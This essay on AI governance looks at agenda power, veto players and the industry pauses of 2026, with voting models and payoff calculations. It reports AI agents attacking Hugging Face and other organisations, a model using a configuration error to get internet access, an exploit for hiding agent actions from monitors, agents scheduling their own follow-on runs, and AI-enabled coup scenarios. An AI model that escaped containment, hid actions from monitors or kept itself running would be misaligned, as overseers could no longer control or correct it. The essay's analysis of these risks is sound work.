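Automated defence is the right answer for some harms. Sandberg gives the example of an airbag, which must trigger within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. No human could make these decisions in time, and few people would want to make them. Both systems respond to something sensors can measure well, and a false alarm does limited damage.

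Nuclear weapons are the opposite case. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. A computer that launched a counterstrike by itself would easily respond in time, but it could also start a war over a faulty sensor reading. When the response is irreversible and dangerous, it is better to gain time, for example by making weapons that can survive a first strike, than to remove people from the decision.

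The general objection to automated defence is that it restores control over the attacker by taking the decision away from people. Sandberg describes the pressure on drone pilots, who become the slowest part of the system as the rest of it gets faster. Moral responsibility takes time, but pilots will be blamed for both poor performance and questionable actions. A commander who wants better results therefore has a reason to remove the pilot from the system. If the other side does the same, neither can put people back without falling behind.

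Defenders of automation can reply that people still make the decision, just earlier. The Chicago exchange chose its conditions for a pause in advance, with time to think and to consult its members. That is often better than a rushed decision during a crisis. Sandberg makes a similar point about rapid AI development, which may leave time only for responses planned beforehand.

This reply seems right where designers can describe the danger in advance and test the trigger. It is weaker against agents that look for ways around a safeguard. The Medicare portal's blocks faced an opponent that studied how to avoid setting them off, which an airbag sensor does not. Defences against such opponents need frequent changes, and if another AI system makes them, people may end up approving updates they have no time to examine. The exchange's managers can change the five-second rule after seeing how it works.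 People have similar control over an automated cyber defence only if someone has the authority to change its triggers and enough time between attacks to find out what it has been blocking.

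## Scheduling: who decides what starts, stops and comes first

The managers of the Chicago exchange are far slower than the firms that trade on it, but they decide when trading opens, what triggers a halt and how long the halt lasts. A judge who sets a trial date has similar power, as does a chair who decides what a committee votes on first. This power doesn't depend on speed. If everyone had ten times as long to respond, the fastest trader would lose most of their advantage, but the chair would still have full control over the order of votes.

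### How a chair can make any option win

Suppose the three directors of an AI company have to decide what to do with a new data centre. They can train the next model (A), do safety research (B) or serve more customers (C).

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the directors vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result:

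| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The option that comes last always wins, so a chair who wants A can secure it by putting it last, even without a vote. A would win a third of the time if the order were random. The chair raises that probability to 1, which is a power of 2/3 on Dahl's measure.

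The directors might think ahead. If A comes last, Ben can work out that B would beat C and then lose to A, his least favourite option. He would do better to vote for C at the start, because C would then win both votes. But a chair who expects this can still get A by putting C against A first and B last. Chloe knows that C would lose to B in the final vote, so she votes for A, which then beats B.

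Richard McKelvey (1976) proved a much more general result in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models*. When people vote on several things at once, such as how much to spend on each of two projects, there is usually no option that beats all the others. A chair can then lead the voters from any option to any other by a series of majority votes, even to one they all like less. This works only if the chair knows everyone's preferences and fully controls the agenda, and the voters don't anticipate later votes. Real committees are more stable than this, partly because members can make their own proposals.

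The order of votes also doesn't matter if the options lie on a single line. If directors are choosing a start date for a training run, and each prefers dates closer to their own favourite, the middle director's favourite beats every other date. A chair who dislikes that date can stop it from winning only by keeping it off the list.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a simpler case in which one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback, $q$. Let $m$ be the deciding voter's favourite amount, and suppose she judges other amounts only by their distance from it. If $q$ is below $m$, a proposer who wants as much as possible can get

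$$x = 2m - q.$$

Suppose the deciding member of a company's board wants 60% of the company's chips to go to a new training run, and the share stays at 40% if the board rejects the chief executive's proposal. The executive can get as much as 80%, because 80% is no further than 40% from the member's preferred 60%. If the fallback were 55%, the executive could get at most 65%. The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse for the deciding member, so whoever sets the fallback also has power, and may use it long before anyone votes.

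### Agents that set their own next task

When a person has to start every run, an agent stays idle until someone acts. Since January 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT have been able to schedule tasks, so a run can begin while nobody is watching, although a person still chose the time. The larger change comes when an agent can schedule its own tasks, such as checking a website again tomorrow, because it then continues unless someone stops it.

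Ending the current run also achieves less, because the next one is already in the queue. The operator has to delete the tasks the agent scheduled and withdraw its permission to create more. If the agent has set up tasks on a rented server, the operator has to find those too.

How much this matters depends on how many further runs each run schedules. If the average is $k$ and $k$ is below 1, a single run leads to an expected total of

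$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

runs, including itself. That is 2 runs if $k$ is 0.5 and 10 if $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1.1, the expected number keeps growing, and the run that started it all has about 117 descendants in the fiftieth generation alone. A small change in an agent's habits can therefore turn a task that finishes by itself into one that doesn't.

Operators can prevent this by making each new task use part of the budget of the run that created it, so the total can't exceed what a person first approved. They can also make every scheduled task expire unless somebody renews it, so that the agent again stops if nobody acts. Renewal is a weak safeguard, though, if people approve long lists without reading them.

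It also requires a complete record of what the agent has done. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

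An agent can also control the agenda of the person it works for. If it works overnight and offers its user three options in the morning, the user may never learn of a fourth. If it asks for approval only when the work is nearly finished, refusing means throwing that work away. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the user will accept a wider range of proposals when the fallback is worse. Asking the same question before most of the work begins would give the user a better choice.

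### Who gets the chips first

Within an AI company, training runs, safety tests, experiments and paying customers all compete for the same chips. Suppose a training run and a safety study each need a whole cluster for 30 days. Both get the same computing power whichever goes first, but if the study goes first, its results can change how the company trains the model. If it goes second, the model already exists, customers may be waiting for it, and the researchers can only recommend changes.

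A promise of computing power is worth much less without a delivery date. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to that share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. The leaders could keep postponing delivery without clearly breaking the promise. The promised amount was based on what OpenAI had in 2023, so it would also have become a smaller share of the total as the company added computing power. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the original stock would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

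Staff time is scarce too. Anthropic used its delay in November to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company says it also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count suggests that a large backlog of security work had been waiting behind other projects, though it doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

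### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had decided in advance, under less pressure, when it would pause, but the new policy leaves more of that decision to managers in the middle of a race.

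The companies then paused more often than they had before the change.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October for training |
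| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the discovery that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced its pause on training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks for reward, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It found those break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

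Accounts of what triggered the September pause differ. The Straits Times reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied the pause to incidents over the summer. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. OpenAI reported the restart in a statement on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

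In each case, the company that stopped also decided when to start again. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. They also had no equivalent of a race director, who can show the flag to every driver and penalise those who ignore it.

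### The call to pace the whole field

Employees asked for a slower pace before their chief executives did. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies as one of the forerunners of the later proposals. By August, commentators were discussing "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development.

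Amodei adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that those in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting all training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

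Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump as rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

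Musk's distinction matters for who gains power. If a company keeps training but stops releasing, customers and rivals go without its best models while its own staff can still use them. Cotra wanted to prevent this by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November. It also postponed pre-training and the full internal use of one frontier model, so its pause was more than a delay in sales.

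### A two-week wait between generations

In November, Amodei rejected a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to slow the field down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety and security teams can use the model during those 14 days, before the researchers working on its successors can.

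A 14-day wait would barely slow development at today's speed, but it would matter a great deal if models began to improve themselves quickly. Suppose one generation takes 120 days to build and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take about 240 days, and all later generations combined would take less than six hours. Adding a wait between generations changes the time for ten generations as follows:

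| Wait between generations | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

Every generation after the tenth would then add at least another 14, 60 or 90 days. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The comparison is apt because the wait slows the process most when it would otherwise run fastest. But the example exaggerates the benefit because it assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait. Anthropic can continue that work with older models, and a company could argue that a new model doesn't advance the frontier enough for the rule to apply.

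### Why it is hard to pause alone

Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa write in The Indian Express that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. A simple game in which two laboratories each choose whether to pause shows how this can happen. Lab 1's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | Lab 2 pauses | Lab 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
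| **Lab 1 pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab 1 continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab 2 pauses, Lab 1 gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Lab 2 continues, Lab 1 gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for Lab 1 in both cases, and the same is true for Lab 2. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits OpenAI's argument, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, that shared standards are needed so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

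The result depends on the payoffs, and there is good reason to doubt some of them. The payoff of 4 makes sense only if a laboratory wants to race ahead alone. Constantin reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A company that believed continuing would risk losing that control might value racing alone at only 2. If $q$ is the chance that the other laboratory pauses, pausing is then worth $3q$ on average and continuing is worth $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$, so pausing is better whenever $q$ is above one half. The problem is then trust, because neither company wants to continue if the other pauses, but each fears that the other will continue.

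Verification can change the result even if racing alone is still worth 4. Suppose both laboratories have agreed to pause, and Lab 2 would catch a breach with probability $d$, early enough to restart and reduce Lab 1's payoff from 4 to 1. Cheating is then worth

$$4(1-d) + d = 4 - 3d,$$

which is less than 3 if $d$ is above one third. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every breach, but they do have to catch one in time. If a company can restart training and disclose it three weeks later, its rival may have lost much of the benefit of knowing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its own proposal leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen after a breach.

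It might seem that laboratories should also publish how capable their models are. OpenAI has begun to do this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the pieces of a text $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ as it reads along, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

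Even comparable capability figures could do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams that can skimp on safety to get ahead, and finds that knowing more about one another's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp. Evidence that a rival has stopped is therefore more useful for a pause than evidence of how capable its model is, although a limit based on capability needs both.

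The size of the lead matters too. If a laboratory can pause and still be ahead when it restarts, pausing alone might be worth 2 to it instead of 0. Racing while its rival pauses might also be worth only 2, because it was ahead anyway. Pausing is then its better choice whether the rival pauses (3 against 2) or races (2 against 1). But the laboratory that is behind still has a reason to keep going and catch up. Anthropic's revised scaling policy follows similar reasoning by making a pause depend on a significant lead.

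A company's lead limits how long it can pause without being overtaken. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead, but only about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay, but that research also makes the pause less effective at slowing the field.

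### What would the extra time buy?

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so there is now more to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is an argument about when to use a limited pause, and it is a reason to avoid waiting too long as well as stopping too early, because next year's models will be more informative but may also be harder to contain.

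Slowing down might speed up useful progress. As Venkatesh Rao writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience offers some support, since it had to stop training twice in two months to deal with problems that had already occurred. If a two-week check removes a one-in-three chance of a six-week stoppage, it adds no time on average, and if the chance is higher, it saves time. But this argument only justifies checks that prevent delays to the company itself. It gives the company no reason to wait if the harm would fall on someone else, or if a rival would use the two weeks to overtake it.

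*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* goes much further than pacing. It argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence even if developers learn to make AI systems follow human intentions. The essay lists eight problems that would remain, including misuse, mass unemployment, coups and the treatment of AI systems, and failure on any one could be catastrophic. If each had a 90% chance of being solved in time, independently of the others, the chance of solving all eight would be only 43%. More time would help with all of them. The essay acknowledges that the best objection is that a global pause may be unattainable, but argues that solving every problem in a short time would be even harder. One commenter would rather prepare to pause later, when AI can do much of the work on these problems.

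The main domestic objection is that a slowdown would benefit whichever company is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition is driving companies towards danger, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic is ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The journalist Reed Albergotti adds that a slowdown could help the leading laboratories financially, because each new model costs much more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching AI closely and mostly distrusts the industry. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though his company would sell fewer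 chips if it did. UA.News reports the views of Albergotti, Tabarrok and Huang.

Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain the worry about incumbents. If the fallback is an uncontrolled race, governments that fear it may accept rules that suit the companies proposing them. Amodei wants his rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins. A low threshold could burden start-ups and developers of open models, while a high one would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. The critics' concern is more a reason to have someone else draft competing proposals than to keep the present pace. Companies also can't simply agree on a pace among themselves, because a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful.

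The international objection to a pause is that it would let China catch up. Amodei accepts this as a reason not to stop altogether, and he combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. That reaction shows how hard it will be to persuade China to slow down while denying it chips, because Chinese leaders can reasonably doubt that the request is about safety.

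In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei says yes, he and the advocates of a pause disagree mainly about whether anyone could enforce it. If he says no, they disagree about how much danger people should accept for the benefits of AI, which better verification would not settle.

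## Judging who can refuse and whether refusal works

A chief executive can announce a pause, but other people have to go along with it. Engineers can leave for a company that is still training models, directors can appoint someone who will restart the work, and a government that fears falling behind can press for it to continue. On the institutions account, power therefore belongs to whoever can stop something by refusing to take part. George Tsebelis based *Veto Players* (2002) on a similar idea, comparing political systems by whose agreement a policy change requires. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of such people grows and as they disagree more.

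A veto is the ability to stop a decision. It is formal if a rule grants it and effective if using it would actually stop the decision, and it can be one without the other. The British monarch may refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708. Power-station workers on strike can black out a city, though no rule gives them a say in how the city is run.

Vetoes also expire, so a list of them applies only to one decision at one time. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, someone can still make it switch the model off after release. But once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can run), copies spread and a later refusal achieves very little.

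### Who has to agree to a release?

Suppose a company wants to release a new model through rented data centres. Someone has to approve the release, engineers have to prepare it, and the data centres have to run the model. A court or government could also forbid the release. Whether any of these parties can stop it by refusing depends on whether somebody could overrule them, replace them or work around them, and how quickly.

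| Party | Formal power to refuse | What could defeat a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Usually makes the final decision | The board dismisses them |
| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive | Staff or investors threaten to leave |
| Staff | Can resign, but rarely have a vote | The company replaces them, or only a few go |
| Cloud companies | Whatever their contracts allow | The developer moves to another supplier |
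| Chip makers | Can decline new orders | The developer already has enough chips |
| Courts | Can forbid a release if someone sues and the law supports them | An appeal succeeds, or the ruling comes too late |
| Governments | Whatever powers the law gives them | A court overturns the order |

Suppliers look especially powerful. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of AI computing power. But a chip maker can refuse only future orders, so a developer with full data centres could carry on for a long time. A cloud company could stop a model within minutes, but it would lose a very large customer and might be sued.

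### Counting vetoes with the Banzhaf index

In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure voting power. He showed that the votes of three of the six members of a county board in New York State could never change a result, because any two of the other three members could outvote everyone else.

To calculate the index, one lists every group of parties whose agreement would be enough for a decision to pass. A party is critical to a group if the group would no longer be enough without it. If party $i$ is critical to $\eta_i$ groups, its share of the voting power is

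$$B_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

Suppose a law lets a company release a model only if an auditor or a regulator also agrees. A stricter law would require both to agree. The table shows whose refusal would stop the release under each law.

| Parties in favour | Auditor or regulator | Auditor and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company and auditor | Company, auditor | No release |
| Company and regulator | Company, regulator | No release |
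| All three | Company | Company, auditor, regulator |
| Auditor and regulator | No release | No release |

Under the weaker law, the company is critical three times and the auditor and regulator once each, so the company has 3/5 of the voting power and the others have 1/5 each. Under the stricter law, each party is critical once, so each has 1/3.

These shares can mislead because they always add up to 1. On Dahl's measure, if the other two parties are each equally likely to agree or refuse, the company's agreement raises the chance of a release by 3/4 under the weaker law and 1/4 under the stricter one. The auditor's agreement raises it by 1/4 under both, so the auditor's share grows only because the company's power shrinks. The auditor does gain the ability to block a release alone. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring this ability separately, as the fraction of successful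 groups that would fail without a given party. For the auditor, that fraction rises from 1/3 under the weaker law to 1 under the stricter one.

The same method shows that three large cloud companies each have little power to block a model's release if the developer needs only one of them. Seven groups could release the model, each made up of the developer and at least one cloud company. The developer is critical to all seven, while each cloud company is critical only to the group in which it is the sole supplier. The developer therefore has 7/10 of the voting power and each cloud company has 1/10. A government that could order all three companies to refuse at once would have a veto, which is one reason proposals for regulating AI so often involve computing power.

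The index does not account for how likely anyone is to refuse. If the company pays the auditor and the auditor approves 95% of releases, a regulator's refusal under the weaker law would stop only 5% of the releases the company wanted. The index also counts only parties with a formal vote.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the other four made the decision. A majority required four votes, so each director had a Banzhaf index of 1/6. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, and the staff had no seats, so each had an index of zero.

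By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

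The board clearly had the formal power to remove Altman, and nobody went to court over it. The directors had meant for OpenAI to continue without him, but after Microsoft's offer, keeping him out would have left them with a nearly empty company while he and his colleagues did much the same work elsewhere. Microsoft and the staff probably needed each other to succeed. Many employees might not have risked their jobs without the offer, and Microsoft would have hired only two executives if the staff had stayed. Staff also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion.

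One could instead blame how the directors handled the matter. They gave hardly any explanation, even to senior staff, and a board with a clear public case might have held out. Their defeat was also only partial, since Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an outside investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

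OpenAI has since restructured, and its nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that governs safety and security practices across the company (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee can hold back a release. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the committee, thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, though he speaks only for himself and has one vote. If the committee ever blocked a major release against the chief executive's wishes, its decision would face the same test as the 2023 dismissal, and it would have a better chance of prevailing if some staff and investors already supported it.

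### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

Governments have shown that they can stop a release with much less warning. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that, to be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

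The government was concerned about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that let users search code for security flaws. Anthropic said in a statement that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that a competing model, GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. If so, the order gave the government complete control over whether people could use Fable 5, but much less over whether they could use AI to find security flaws.

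Two days earlier, Anthropic had itself asked for stricter oversight, including a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA în urma unui ordin*, which relays a Reuters report. The company objected that the order did not follow a fair, fact-based process. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and its complaint is reasonable, but a process that would satisfy it might not work in an emergency, because a government that has to document its case first may act too late. Without that requirement, a government can shut down a product on a rumour or to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

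The order worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. But the product line continued, and anyone could use Fable 5.2 by November.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply

The legal fight was about a refusal in the opposite direction. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It then wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, and the department made the label official in early March 2026. Defense contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in military work. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive the label, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another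 round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

The department used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains the difference. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk mainly in terms of hostile or malicious acts, whereas the law in the Washington case covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works.

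The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that block certain tasks. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use these restrictions to stop Claude from doing work the military considered necessary and permitted, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The fear had some basis, since PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

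Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a company that enforces its limits honestly and openly does not pose the kind of risk for which the government may blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction seems important for anyone who wants companies to be able to refuse. A buyer can plan around a limit that the seller announces in advance, but not around a hidden one. If the law treats both as threats, companies have less reason to be open about their limits.

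The two cases also show how legal vetoes combine, because the department could keep Claude out of military work if either of its two designations survived. Its position was like that of a company that needs either an auditor or a regulator, so the department had 3/5 of the voting power and each court had 1/5. Judge Lin's ruling was still in force after the appeal, but it couldn't bring Anthropic back into Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

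Whether Anthropic's refusal worked depends on the outcome in question. Nobody forced it to drop its two limits, so it had an effective veto over using Claude for the purposes they ruled out. It had much less power over whether the military builds autonomous weapons with AI, because the department can buy from another company. The department could not get Claude on its own terms, but it made refusing expensive. Other suppliers will have noticed, and that may affect later contracts more than either ruling does.

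### Replacing the people who might disobey

Companies and courts can obstruct a government that wants to do something illegal, and so can the people it needs to carry out its orders. In August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. He thinks autonomous systems may soon let states use force without it.

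The central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is that AI systems could do work for which plotters would once have needed people, any of whom might have refused or told someone. The paper warns about models with hidden loyalties, but plotters could also replace people in other ways. A head of state could openly have military AI systems built to obey him alone, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack other forces' equipment.

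80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of how many people large projects have needed. A coup can need far fewer, and some have succeeded with only a few battalions that persuaded the rest of the army to stay out of it. Plotters may therefore need to automate only enough of an army to make resistance look hopeless.

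An illegal order can become much more likely to get through when AI systems that always obey replace people who might refuse. Suppose the order has to pass through ten people, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten obey with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the AI systems take over eight of the jobs, the probability that the order gets through rises to $0.8^2$, or 64%.

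But AI systems don't have to be obedient. Suppose copies of a single model did all ten jobs and always made the same decision. If developers had trained the model to refuse illegal orders 99% of the time, the order would get through only 1% of the time, which is much safer than relying on the ten people. Human refusal has never been very dependable, as the long history of soldiers firing on crowds shows. But whoever can retrain the model can change its decision in all ten jobs at once. The Pentagon's complaint was about lawful work, not coups, but it is still a warning, because a government that may exclude a supplier for building refusals into a model can choose a supplier that leaves them out.

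Some proposed remedies try to stop a few people from gaining this kind of control. 80,000 Hours thinks that auditing models' goals and improving security inside AI companies should be a fairly practical way to make it harder for people to train AI to serve their own interests. Hadshar, interviewed by the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that a legislature or court could keep up with an executive that uses them. These measures are easier to adopt early, because the people they are meant to restrain may later be able to remove them.

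### How likely is control by a handful of people?

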